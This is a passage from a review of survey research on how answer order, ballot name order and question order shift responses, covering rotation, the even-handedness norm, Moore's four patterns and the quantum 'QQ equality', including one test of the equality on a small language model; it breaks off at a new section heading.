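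They also considered questions such as "Do you think that President Bill Clinton is trustworthy or dangerous?", which can sound like a yes-or-no question if the interviewer pauses after "trustworthy". The recency effects for these questions did not differ significantly from those for questions that make people wait. One reason may be that speakers pause longer at the end of a sentence than in the middle. To check, the researchers measured pauses in recordings of 71 Gallup interviews. Interviewers paused for an average of 0.38 seconds after the opening sentence of a question that sounded complete, and 0.32 seconds before the "or" in a question that could sound like yes-or-no. The difference is only marginally significant and comes from one question of each type.

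A small order effect doesn't prove that people are thinking harder, so it isn't enough reason to begin every question with a sentence that sounds complete. Some satisficers may settle on the first option because they have formed an answer early, while others wait and settle on the last. These choices would cancel out, and the total would show no order effect. Holbrook and colleagues had no data that could separate this from a real improvement in the answers.

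### Rating scales and screens

The experiments described so far offered distinct answers, such as different qualities or opposing views. Order matters less when the options form a scale, perhaps because someone who has heard "excellent" and "very good" can guess what follows. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* reviews ten studies, published over half a century, that reversed the order of options on agreement and similar scales. In nine of them, the average answer moved by 0.04 to 0.18 standard deviations, which is less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale where answers typically vary by about one point. In the tenth, it moved by 0.66 standard deviations.

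People who answer online usually read the options, so the theory predicts primacy. A small screen might strengthen it by hiding the end of the list, but an experiment with a volunteer online panel in Russia found no stronger primacy on phones than on computers. The layout may matter more than the device. Kolbas (2019) studied the National Student Survey, a British web survey in which mobile respondents were randomly given either grids of buttons or drop-down lists. Drop-down lists made smartphone users less likely to give every item the same rating, but they also increased primacy. A drop-down list hides all the options until the respondent opens it, and choosing one near the bottom takes more effort, so someone looking for an acceptable answer has more reason to stop early.

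### Names on a ballot

Voters also read a ballot as a list, and those who know little about the candidates may choose the first acceptable name. Miller and Krosnick (1998) studied the 1992 election returns in Ohio and found reliable effects of name order in 48 percent of 118 races. Nearly all of these effects favored the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percent. The effects were stronger when the ballot did not list the candidates' parties and when a race had received little publicity. Miller and Krosnick also allow for the reversal that Schwarz and Hippler describe, in which a voter who can think only of reasons against the candidates may reject the early names and choose a later one.

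California offers a better test because officials there decide the order of names by lottery. Until 1975, state law put incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. The California Supreme Court struck down that rule, and the legislature replaced it with a lottery in which officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random. The resulting alphabet sets the order of names in the first of the state's 80 Assembly districts. In each district after that, the top name from the previous district moves to the bottom.

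Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study 473 candidates in statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. Their results conflict with an earlier analysis of the 2000 presidential election by Krosnick, Miller and Tichy, who reported that George W. Bush did 9.5 points better where he was listed first than where he was listed last. If that estimate were right, name order could decide even the most publicized races.

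Ho and Imai argue that most of the 9.5 points came from where Republicans lived. There were seven candidates, so Bush was listed first in every seventh district, or 11 or 12 of the 80. The lottery randomized only the starting order, and the rotation determined the order in the other districts. The districts that listed Bush first happened to be more Republican than those that listed him last. The share of registered Republicans, recorded before the election, varied with his ballot position in almost the same way as his vote did. When Ho and Imai compared the districts that listed him first with all the others, his advantage fell to about one point and was not statistically significant. The original comparison also implied that Al Gore lost 4.5 points by being listed first, which is hard to explain as an effect of ballot order.

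Testing each candidate separately creates a further problem. If ballot order had no effect, and a researcher ran seven independent tests that each had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

Ho and Imai therefore looked for patterns over many races and many lotteries. In general elections, being listed first changed Democrats' vote share by 0.05 percentage points and Republicans' by −0.06, with standard errors of about half a point. Minor-party candidates typically gained 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is large relative to their few votes. In primaries, where all the candidates on a ballot belong to the same party, Democrats gained 1.9 points and Republicans 2.2. Candidates for superintendent of education, the only nonpartisan office in the data, gained about 2 points in general elections and 3.4 in primaries. Ho and Imai estimate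 that name order might have changed the winner in as many as 12 percent of the primary races.

These figures are closer to the Ohio results than the dispute over Bush suggests. Both studies found gains of 2 or 3 points where voters had no party label to guide them. Their results differ for famous candidates in general elections, where the Californian evidence is stronger because it combines many lotteries. But with a standard error of half a point, it can't rule out an effect of nearly one point for a major-party candidate, which would be enough to decide a very close election.

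Name order also affected results in Danish local and regional elections, where voters can choose a party without picking a candidate. Blom-Hansen (2014) found the effect in data on more than 10,000 candidates on 103 ballot papers, using elections in which the ballot design had assigned some top positions more or less at random.

### What rotation can and can't repair

Pollsters and election officials usually deal with order effects by rotation, which means giving different people the options in different orders. The Gallup Organization does this, but Holbrook and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of survey organizations did not.

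Until 2008, New Hampshire officials put the names on primary ballots in random order and rotated them from precinct to precinct, so that each candidate came first for about the same number of voters. *Election by Lottery* (Miller, 2010) describes how the state dropped the rotation that year and drew one letter as the starting point for every ballot. The letter was Z, so the list continued with A, B and C, which put Hillary Clinton above Barack Obama on every Democratic ballot. Clinton won, although polls had shown her as many as 13 points behind. Her position may have helped, but nobody can estimate by how much, because without rotation every precinct used the same order.

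Rotation puts every option in the favored position equally often. If there are J candidates and coming first is worth g points to each, rotation gives each one a bonus of g/J points. With six candidates and a gain of 3 points, everyone gets half a point, and the differences between candidates stay the same. The differences are preserved exactly only if all the candidates gain equally from coming first.

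In a poll with two options, rotation averages the results from the two orders. On the oil question, 64 percent chose "plenty" under one order and 77 percent under the other, so a pollster who rotates will get about 70.5 percent. One who uses a single order will get about 64 or 77 percent, depending on the order.

However, 70.5 percent is not necessarily what people would say if they thought carefully. Suppose 13 percent of people chose whichever option they heard last and everyone else was unaffected by the order. Rotation counts half of them for each side. If all of the 13 percent would have chosen "plenty" after some thought, the right figure is 77 percent, and if none would have, it is 64 percent. Rotation gives the right figure only if they would have divided evenly.

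Rotation also doesn't remove the order effect from any one person's answer. A respondent who heard "plenty" last and chose it may have believed it or may have picked the last thing she heard, and the interviewer would record the same answer either way. Krosnick and Alwin made this point about their card of 13 qualities. Randomizing the order for each person would turn a consistent bias into random error, but it would not correct anyone's choices.

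That error can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that 80 percent of people with and without a college education would support a policy if they thought about it. Now suppose that 5 percent of the college group and 30 percent of the other group simply choose by position. Rotation divides these people evenly between the two sides, which gives

college group: 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 78.5 percent
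other group: 0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 50 = 71 percent

The poll would show a gap of 7.5 points between groups that actually agree. Gallup's average shifts suggest that far fewer people choose by position on a typical question, although people whose choices cancel out would not show up in those averages.

The same problem can arise in elections where voters rank the candidates. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* examines mayoral and congressional elections held in 2022. Voters seemed less susceptible to particular positions on the ballot, but its design could still affect their rankings through "pattern ranking", where someone fills in the ranks according to the layout, for example straight down the page. Randomizing the order of the names spreads these rankings over all the candidates, but the rankings still don't express a preference and may affect who wins. The paper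 therefore suggests considering remedies that do not rely only on randomization or rotation.

To improve individual answers, a researcher has to make the question easier or give people a reason to think. Krosnick and Alwin suggested shortening the list, or telling respondents beforehand that the question is difficult and needs extra concentration, but had not tested either idea. Holbrook and colleagues recommend simpler language and shorter questionnaires. Shorter questionnaires alone can't solve the problem, since the Gallup interviews in which they found these effects averaged 18 minutes or less.

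## The effect of earlier questions

In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news home. Thirty-seven percent said yes when this question came first, and 73 percent said yes when it followed a question about whether a Communist country such as Russia should let in American reporters. Hyman and Sheatsley published the experiment in 1950, and *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) cites it as an example of a question-order effect, in which an earlier question changes the answers to a later one. The 36-point shift is much larger than Rugg's forbid/allow gap, although the question and its answer options stayed the same.

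Stark and colleagues describe question-order effects as relatively rare, and most common when two questions in a row deal with the same or a very similar topic. But Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, cites two studies in which an earlier question changed the answers to a later one even with several others in between.

### The norm of even-handedness

A respondent who hears only the question about Communist reporters may think of propaganda or spying and say no. One who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters is more likely to notice that saying no would be unfair. In 1983 Schuman and Ludwig attributed such effects to a *norm of even-handedness*, the idea that if one of two rivals gets a right, the other should get it too.

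The norm can also lower support. In a 1982 supplement to the General Social Survey, 43.4 percent strongly favored a compulsory year of national service for young men when that question came first, but 33.1 percent did when it followed a question about the same program for young women. Smith found that most or all of this drop, depending on how he grouped the answers, came from people who opposed service for women.

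Schuman and Ludwig's examples included a 1947 Gallup poll that asked separately whether labor unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat political candidates. When each question came first, more people supported union spending than business spending. Asking about the other group first lowered support for union spending and raised support for business spending.

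Stark and colleagues propose that an effect of this kind requires three conditions. Respondents must accept the norm. They must view the two sides differently, because someone who would give unions and businesses the same answer has nothing to adjust. And they must not think of fairness until they hear the second question, or their first answer would already take it into account.

To test this, Stark and colleagues used probability samples totaling 25,640 people in 12 countries, surveyed mostly online between 2013 and 2015. The question about campaign money went to 11 samples in ten of the countries. In seven samples, one side was significantly more popular than the other when each question came first, so the second condition held. The table gives the percentage who would allow each side to spend money in those seven samples and in the 1947 poll.

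| Sample | Businesses, asked first | Businesses, after unions | Unions, asked first | Unions, after businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947 | 13.3 | 23.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |
| United States, 2014 | 37.0 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 37.8 |
| Canada | 17.5 | 23.4 | 24.1 | 18.7 |
| United Kingdom | 19.8 | 25.0 | 27.8 | 25.8 |
| Netherlands | 9.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 14.6 |
| Denmark | 46.1 | 47.8 | 33.0 | 38.2 |
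| Taiwan | 20.7 | 19.3 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Iceland | 8.6 | 12.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The American effect was still there 67 years later. In 2014, among people asked about unions first, support was 43.4 percent for unions and 43.1 percent for businesses. Among people asked about businesses first, it was 37.0 percent for businesses and 37.8 percent for unions. The first question set the level of support for both sides, and the Canadian figures are similar.

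In the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Denmark and Taiwan, the norm seems to have worked in only one direction. The less popular side gained when it came second, but the more popular side did not lose significantly. British respondents who had just answered about businesses gave unions 6 points more support. Perhaps people who have granted a right to the side they prefer feel obliged to grant it to the other side, while people who have refused it to the side they dislike feel less pressure to refuse it to the side they prefer.

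The results from Iceland contradict the theory. Businesses were more popular than unions there, so asking about businesses first should have raised support for unions. Instead, support for unions stayed at about 4 percent, while support for businesses rose from 8.6 to 12.9 percent when the question about unions came first. This widened the gap, which even-handedness should have narrowed.

In the other four samples, two from Germany and one each from Norway and Sweden, neither side was significantly more popular and the order made no significant difference, as the theory predicts. The Norwegian experiment may have missed a small effect, though, which weakens its support for the theory. Its sample had about 1,170 people, roughly half as many as the Dutch one. Unions led businesses by 4.4 points, almost the same as in the Netherlands, and both shifts went in the expected direction, up 2.8 points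 for businesses and down 2.2 for unions.

The test also uses the same figure, support for businesses when asked about first, both to judge whether the two sides differ in popularity and to measure how much support for businesses shifts. If that figure came out too low by chance, the sample would be more likely both to meet the condition and to show a rise. This probably can't explain rises of 4 to 6 points in four separate countries, all significant at the 1 percent level, but it may have made them look larger.

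The evidence was weaker for the idea that the effect depends on people not thinking of fairness too early. If educated people are quicker to think of it, the effect should be weaker among them. Narayan and Krosnick had found this pattern when they pooled four earlier experiments, and it also appeared in the 2014 American sample. But only one of the other 43 tests by Stark and colleagues was significant, about what chance would produce. The effect on support for businesses was stronger in more individualistic countries, with a correlation of 0.82. Stark and colleagues suggest that people in more collectivistic countries may already think of fairness during the first question. But this comparison used only eight countries, and mainly contrasted English-speaking countries and the Netherlands with Northern Europe.

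Schuman and Presser retested the reporters experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. Smith published counts from a later repeat. If the counts are read as his text describes them, they imply that 57 percent of respondents would admit Russian reporters when asked about them first, and 76 percent when asked after the question about American reporters.

A multi-laboratory project by Klein and colleagues (2014) ran the experiment in 36 samples, with North Korea or another country in place of "communist countries". The effect was significant in about a third of the samples and clear when the project pooled them all. Stark and colleagues point out that 28 of the samples had fewer than 150 people. With 75 people per version, the margin of error on a shift can reach 16 points, which means many of these samples could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 15 points.

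### Abortion, subtraction and contrast

In 1979 Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who does not want any more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and whether a pregnant woman should be able to get one if there is a strong chance of serious defect in the baby. Support for legal abortion in the married woman's case was 60.7 percent when that question came first and 48.1 percent when it came second, a drop of 12.6 points. Support in the case of a birth defect was 84.0 percent when asked first and 83.0 percent when asked second. Each order had about 300 respondents, so the margin of error on the drop is about 8 points.

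Support for the married woman fell further below support for the more popular case. If respondents had been trying to be even-handed, it would have moved closer. Researchers have proposed two main explanations.

One explanation is *subtraction*. A respondent who has just answered a question about birth defects may assume that the researcher isn't asking about them again, and that the married woman has some other reason for not wanting a child. If the possibility of a birth defect was part of why the respondent sympathized, ruling it out lowers support.

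The other explanation is *perceptual contrast*. A medium weight feels light to someone who has just put down a heavy one. Similarly, not wanting more children may seem a weaker reason for an abortion when respondents have just been asked about a very strong one.

In 1985, Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber found evidence against subtraction when they asked people why they favored or opposed legal abortion for the married woman. According to Stark and colleagues, none of the respondents mentioned a birth defect. If they weren't thinking of birth defects, they couldn't have been subtracting that case. This evidence may not be decisive by itself, because people can't always report everything that influenced an answer.

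Smith made a different objection. He divided Schuman and Presser's respondents by whether they accepted a birth defect as grounds for abortion. Subtraction should affect only those who accepted it, since the others had no favorable reason to take away. But when the birth-defect question came first, support for allowing the married woman an abortion was 13.1 points lower among those who accepted a birth defect as grounds and 12.8 points lower among those who rejected it. The comparison is fair because the order barely changed how many people accepted it. But only 99 people rejected it, so the 12.8-point drop is about two standard errors from zero.

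Contrast can explain both drops. Someone who opposes abortion in either case can still see a birth defect as the better reason and judge the married woman's reason more harshly beside it. But both drops also fit an explanation that Smith calls *redefinition*. When the question about the married woman comes first, people may imagine various hardships behind her decision. When it follows the question about birth defects, they may take it to be only about a woman who simply wants no more children, whatever they think about abortion for birth defects.

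Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in all 14 of their samples. In 11, a birth defect was the more accepted reason when comparing answers to each question asked first, which both subtraction and contrast require. Support for the married woman fell in 10 of these 11 samples when her question came second. It dropped by 10.2 points in one American sample and by 5.5 in another, where the drop fell just short of significance. The largest drops were in the two German samples, at 20.6 and 20.8 points. The order hardly affected answers about birth defects in any sample.

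The exception was Japan, where support for the married woman having an abortion was 41.2 percent when that question came first and 42.9 percent when it came second. The Japanese version asked whether it would be "OK" for the woman to abort, not whether she should be able to get a legal abortion, and Japan was the only country that used only face-to-face interviews. Either difference might explain the result.

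Denmark, Norway and Sweden are a bigger problem for the theory. In Denmark, 91.5 percent supported abortion for the married woman when that question came first, and 91.4 percent supported it for a birth defect. In Norway the figure was 85.9 percent for both. People there apparently saw no difference between the two reasons, so neither subtraction nor contrast should have had much effect. But when the question about the married woman came second, support fell by 9.9 points in Denmark, 10.7 in Norway and 3.4 in Sweden. Across all the samples, the gap in support between the two reasons was practically unrelated to the size of the drop.

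Stark and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question may have hidden a difference in how strong people found the two reasons. Danes might say yes to both while finding one stronger, just as a person might call two stones "heavy" even though one weighs much more. A rating scale could test this. Redefinition would explain the Scandinavian results more directly. People could have supported the married woman at first because they imagined good reasons on her behalf, then changed their minds when the earlier question made those reasons seem less likely.

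Subtraction takes some mental effort, so Stark and colleagues expected it to be stronger among educated people. Three of their 56 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce. A combined analysis of all the samples suggested a slightly weaker effect among educated people, the opposite of what they had expected. They conclude that subtraction is probably not the cause, but leave contrast open as a possible explanation.

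These effects changed the percentages but hardly changed how the countries compared with one another. For each of the four questions, the correlation between the countries' results under the two orders was at least 0.91.

### General questions after specific ones

A question about a person's life as a whole covers her marriage, her health, her job and much else. When a survey asks about one of these first, her answer about her whole life can move toward her answer to the earlier question, which researchers call *assimilation*, or away from it, which they call a *contrast effect*.

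Both can follow from the same earlier question. Suppose a woman rates her marriage M and the rest of her life O, and judges her general happiness as

G = wM + (1 − w)O

where w is the weight that she gives to her marriage. If M is 8, O is 6 and w is 0.3, her general happiness is 6.6. A question about her marriage may bring it to mind and raise w to 0.5, so that G rises to 7. But if she takes the general question to be about everything except her marriage, w falls to zero and G drops to 6. For a woman with a bad marriage and an otherwise good life, both shifts go the other way.

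The 1980 General Social Survey asked married people about their marriage and their general happiness, varying which question came first. Smith's counts imply that 42 percent called themselves very happy in general when the marriage question came first, compared with 34 percent when the general question did. This is assimilation, and it fits with most people calling their marriage very happy. Among those people, asking about marriage first raised the share who were very happy in general from 47.5 to 56.1 percent. Among people with less happy marriages, the share was 8.8 percent when the general question came first and 11.5 percent when the marriage question did.

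Smith concludes that the effect was largely confined to the happily married. But the two increases, 8.6 and 2.7 points, differ by about one standard error, so chance could explain the difference. He also notes that his overall result conflicts with that of a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser. Their respondents may have more often left their marriage out of the general question, but neither survey asked people what they had been thinking of.

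A later example suggests assimilation. In a December 2008 poll described in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 88 percent of people who had just been asked whether they approved of President Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78 percent of those who had not been asked. The earlier question probably led people to give Bush more weight when they judged the state of the country.

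Kalton found a shift in the opposite direction in Britain. People rated general driving standards more favorably just after a question about young drivers' standards. He suspected that they left young drivers out of the general rating because they had already rated them. Smith proposed checking this by asking respondents afterwards whether they had been thinking mostly about young, middle-aged or older drivers. If Kalton was right, fewer people would mention young drivers when the question about them had come first. The same method could show what respondents imagine about the married woman who wants no more children.

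*Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes another experiment, in which interviewers telephoned 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho. Answers about the state's economy changed when the question followed a similar one about the local economy. The researchers also varied the position of an open-ended question, which can help show what people have in mind.

### The same question can move people in different directions

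The effect of an earlier question often depends on how a person answered it. The 1978 General Social Survey asked some people whether they agreed with statements of discontent, such as "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer", before asking how much confidence they had in major companies, and asked others about companies first. Among people who agreed that the rich get richer, 11.9 percent of those asked about discontent first had a great deal of confidence in companies, compared with 22.6 percent of those asked about companies first. Among people who disagreed, the order made almost no difference (38.9 and 39.2 percent).

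Smith then counted how many of the six statements each person had agreed with. Among people who agreed with none, confidence was 11.5 points higher after the statements, but the group was so small that the rise could be due to chance. The largest drop, 22.9 points, was among people who agreed with exactly three. He suspected that many people in this middle group had weak opinions, which an earlier question could sway more easily. But they were no less educated than others and no more likely to say "don't know", so he called the explanation plausible but unproven.

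In the 1976 survey, Smith found that people were less likely to call their taxes too high after answering questions about government spending, except for the strongest opponents of spending. The spending questions may have reminded most people that their taxes paid for programs they wanted to keep or expand, and reminded opponents of what they disliked paying for.

An earlier question can also affect what people say about themselves. People report being victims of crime more often after answering other questions about crime. Smith suggests that the earlier questions may jog their memories, make them include events from before the period in question, or encourage them to exaggerate. A series of questions on politics usually raises people's reported interest in politics. But Bishop and colleagues found that reported interest fell when the series included difficult knowledge questions that most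 people couldn't answer. Respondents may have concluded that they couldn't be very interested if they knew so little.

### Moore's four patterns

When two questions ask for the same kind of judgment, their order can change the answers to both. In 2002, David Moore sorted these effects into four patterns, depending on whether each question gained or lost support when it came second. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports the full results of his four examples, all from Gallup polls in the 1990s.

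Moore's example of a *consistency* effect is a September 1997 poll that asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50 percent said he was, and among those asked about Gore first, 68 percent said he was. When the same men came second, the figures were 57 percent for Clinton and 60 percent for Gore, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3. Moore thought people saw the president and his vice president as similar, so an opinion about one carried over to the other.

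The table shows all four patterns. It leaves out people who did not answer yes or no, so its figures for Clinton and Gore differ slightly from those above. For the questions on racial hostility, "yes" means the respondent said that many or almost all members of one race dislike the other.

| Pattern | Question | Yes when asked first | Yes when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (the two move closer) | Clinton honest | 53.5 | 58.8 |
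| | Gore honest | 76.2 | 66.7 |
| Contrast (the two move apart) | Gingrich honest | 47.6 | 40.9 |
| | Dole honest | 68.7 | 71.4 |
| Additive (both rise) | Whites dislike blacks | 41.6 | 53.9 |
| | Blacks dislike whites | 46.1 | 56.0 |
| Subtractive (both fall) | Pete Rose in the Hall of Fame | 66.2 | 53.9 |
| | Joe Jackson in the Hall of Fame | 48.3 | 35.6 |

The example of Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the Republican leaders of the House and the Senate in 1995, has the weakest statistical support. Gingrich's drop is just under two standard errors and Dole's rise is less than one, so a repeat of the survey could easily produce a different pattern. The shifts in the additive and subtractive examples are all at least three standard errors from zero.

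The patterns describe results but don't explain them. The spending questions about unions and businesses produced a consistency effect in the United States, but fairness between rivals seems to explain it better than any similarity between them. A researcher who knows only that two politicians belong to the same party also can't tell whether to expect the Clinton and Gore pattern or the Gingrich and Dole one.

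### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer found a regularity that three of the four patterns share. If some people answer question A and then B, and others answer B and then A, the share of people who give different answers to the two questions should be the same in both groups:

p(A yes, B no) + p(A no, B yes) = p(B yes, A no) + p(B no, A yes)

Under the *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question", the order of questions A and B can change how many people say yes to A or to B, but not how many say yes to one and no to the other.

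The Clinton and Gore poll shows how this works. The table gives the percentage of respondents with each pair of answers.

| Who is honest | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0 | 56.3 |
| Clinton only | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Gore only | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| Neither | 28.9 | 21.3 |

In the group asked about Clinton first, 4.47 + 17.67 = 22.14 percent gave different answers about the two men. In the group asked about Gore first, 2.55 + 19.91 = 22.46 percent did, a difference of only 0.32 points. Asking about Gore first raised the share who trusted both men by about 7 points and lowered the share who trusted neither by about the same amount. These shifts are consistent with the equality because people who trusted both men and people who trusted neither all gave matching answers.

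One poll can't test the equality very precisely. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is about 2.8 points here, so a true difference of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Why quantum probability predicts it

The equality comes from the mathematics physicists use when the order of two measurements affects the results. In *Quantum Cognition*, Busemeyer and Wang (2015) use this mathematics to describe how answering one question may change a person's state of mind before the next. They stress that they are not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer.

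In the model, an arrow S of length 1 represents a person's beliefs, and each possible answer corresponds to a direction or set of directions. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection, or shadow, onto that direction or set. After the person answers, her arrow points along the projection, and this new arrow determines the probabilities of her answers to the next question.

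Wang and Busemeyer give a simplified example in which the "yes" directions for Clinton and Gore are 45 degrees apart. The arrow starts near both, so 70 percent say yes to Clinton when the question about him comes first, and 96 percent say yes to Gore when the question about him comes first. Answering about one man leaves the arrow at 45 degrees to both the "yes" and "no" directions for the other, so each man gets 50 percent when the question about him comes second. The example exaggerates the actual effect, but it shows how one answer can change the starting point for the next.

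The equality follows from a few lines of algebra. Let P_A and P_B be the projections onto "yes" for A and B, so that 1 − P_A and 1 − P_B are the projections onto "no". If A comes first, the probability of two different answers is

|(1 − P_B) P_A S|² + |P_B (1 − P_A) S|²

Projecting onto the same answer twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P_A² = P_A. Multiplying out the squares then leaves the sum

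P_A + P_B − P_A P_B − P_B P_A

applied to S on both sides. Swapping A and B doesn't change this expression, so the probability of different answers is the same in either order. The equality has no adjustable numbers, which makes it easier to refute than a model that researchers can fit to each new survey.

### Where the equality held and where it failed

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each and found strong support for it. According to Inside Science, they used 70 surveys: the Clinton and Gore poll, three other Gallup polls and 66 Pew Research Center surveys from 2001 to 2011.

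If the equality holds, any increase in the share answering yes to A and no to B must be matched by an equal decrease in the share answering no to A and yes to B. Busemeyer and Wang report a correlation of −0.82 between these two changes across the 70 surveys. Without sampling error, exact equality would give a correlation of −1. The equality also holds automatically when question order has no effect, so the surveys with real order effects provide most of the evidence for it.

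The clearest failure is Moore's subtractive example, about two baseball players banned from the Hall of Fame. When the question about Pete Rose came first, 34.2 percent of respondents gave different answers about the two men, compared with 19.1 percent when the question about Joe Jackson came first. The 15-point difference is more than five standard errors from zero.

Wang and Busemeyer explain that the equality applies only if nothing except the earlier question and its answer changes a person's state of mind. In this poll, interviewers said before each question why the player was ineligible. Rose was ineligible because of charges that he had gambled on baseball games, and Jackson because of charges that he had taken money to fix the 1919 World Series. A person who was asked about Jackson second had therefore received new information since answering about Rose. Excluding this poll is reasonable,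 but Moore had published the example more than a decade before Wang and Busemeyer explained why their model should not fit it. Predicting a failure before anyone had seen the data would be a stronger test.

Even where the equality holds, it doesn't show that people's judgments follow quantum probability. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that ordinary repetition can produce it too. Suppose that a and b are the shares who say yes to A and to B when each comes first. A share r of respondents simply repeat their first answer, and the others answer the second question as if they had not heard the first. The share who give different answers is then

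(1 − r)[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

in either order. Repetition also creates an order effect, because support for B changes by r(a − b) when it comes second, and support for A by r(b − a).

These two changes are equal and opposite, so repetition could help explain why Clinton gained and Gore lost. It can't explain why reported racial hostility rose for both races. Kang also notes that the 2014 study tested a repetition model, which predicted a larger order effect when the two questions differed more in popularity, but the correlation between the two was only 0.04 in the surveys. Repetition doesn't explain order effects in general, but it shows that a survey can satisfy the equality without any quantum process.

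The original quantum model also has trouble with another kind of repetition. Someone who says that Clinton is honest, then answers about Gore, will often give the same answer if asked about Clinton again. In the model, answering about Gore moves the arrow away from the Clinton answer, so she may answer differently the second time. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, explain that the model can't produce both order effects and this tendency to repeat an earlier answer, and they use a broader class of quantum models that can. Kang points out that some broader quantum models can violate the equality, so data that violate it would rule out the original model but not every quantum account.

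Kang also applied the equality to a small open-weight language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from past surveys. For each pair, he asked one question, recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers, and added each answer in turn to the conversation before asking the second question. He then repeated the process with the questions in reverse order.

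The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs. But for 17 of the 18, the model gave one answer a probability above 99 percent at more than half of the points Kang measured. Surveys of people usually contain a mix of opinions, but these results were close to a single fixed answer that could flip when the order changed. Swapping the labels A and B between the two answers changed the verdict for four of the 13 pairs on which Kang tried it. He concludes that the failures are weak evidence of how the model reaches its answers, and recommends checking that the probabilities vary enough before treating them like survey results.

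## Which edits reliably move answers, and what the shifts show about opinions

The table compares the main kinds of edit that researchers have tested since 1940. Shifts are in percentage points, and a negative number means a shift against the usual direction.

| Edit | Typical shift | Range | Tests that found nothing | Can researchers predict the direction? | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
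| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | Fairly large, but very uneven | −14 to 21 | Some topics and samples | Usually | Often, since 1940 |
| "Welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" | 39 | 29 and up | None | Yes | Many times, up to 2010 |
| Agreeing with a claim instead of rejecting its opposite | 5 to 15 | −12 to 43 | A few questions | Yes, 52 of 53 questions | Yes |
| Adding "or oppose" | Small | Up to 9 | Many | Yes | Yes, in pooled data |
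| Spelling out both sides in full | About 1 | 0 to 1 | All five | No | Yes, with no clear effect |
| Adding a reason for one side | Depends on the reason | 0 to about 17 | Common | Yes, if there is an effect | Mostly single experiments |
| Offering "no opinion" | 20 to 25 more people choose it | Varies with the topic | Few | Yes | Yes |
| Offering a middle position | 10 to 20 more people choose it | Up to 49 | Few | Yes | Yes |
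| Reading one of two options last | 2 | Up to 13 | 79 percent | Weakly | Yes |
| Printing an option near the top of a long list | 5 to 17 | 0 to 17 | Common mid-list | Yes | Yes |
| Asking a related question first | 5 to 10 | 0 to 36 | 4 of 11 samples for campaign money | Sometimes | Yes, often smaller |
| Changing the range of a numerical scale | About 20 | 7 to 36 | A third of small samples | Yes | Yes |

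The rows measure different things. Offering "no opinion" draws people to a new answer and often hardly changes the balance between the two sides. The word "forbid" moves people between two existing answers. The "welfare" row shows the largest and most dependable shift, but the wording swap probably changes the subject of the question as well as its tone.

Researchers are better at predicting the direction of a shift than its size. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed the experiments on answer order and found that every order effect with options shown on paper or a card favored the earlier options (primacy). When options were read aloud, nearly all the effects favored the later ones (recency). This pattern covers only the experiments that found an effect. In Gallup's telephone experiments, the option read first did better in 37 percent of cases, mostly by amounts that could be due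 to chance.

### Famous cases and complete sets

The best-known experiments show larger shifts than an ordinary edit usually produces, because a large shift is part of what made them well known. The 13-point shift on the oil question is about six times the average shift in Gallup's 548 experiments.

Selective publication can exaggerate a shift even if every researcher is honest. Suppose many pollsters test a question on which being read last truly gains an option 2.2 points. With 850 people per poll, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so only an observed shift of 6.7 points or more will be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published shift in the expected direction will be at least three times the true one.

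Pooled experiments correct for this, because they include the tests that found little. They also give a rough idea of how much questions differ. Assume that the true shifts in the Gallup experiments follow a bell curve around 2.2 points, with a standard deviation of τ. The observed shifts will then have a standard deviation of

√(3.4² + τ²)

The last option gained significantly in 19.2 percent of the experiments, which implies that τ, the standard deviation of true shifts across questions, is about 4 points. The first option gained significantly in 1.8 percent, which implies a τ of about 2.5. If τ is 3, about two-thirds of questions have a true shift between −1 and 5 points, and in about a quarter the shift is toward the first option. A true shift of 13 points would then be more than three standard deviations above the average.

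The complete sets of studies show a larger effect for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Krosnick's review puts the effect at about 10 points. Across ten studies, an average of 52 percent of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22 percent agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10 percent disagreed with both. In more than 40 studies, answers to pairs such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing" had an average correlation of only −0.22. If people had answered both by their content, the correlation should have been strongly negative.

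These averages come from earlier studies, which may have been more likely to be published if they found an effect. Cruz and colleagues found a gap about half as large, 4.9 points, on a carefully recruited panel, though their questions about campaign news also covered a narrower range of subjects.

### The Many Labs project

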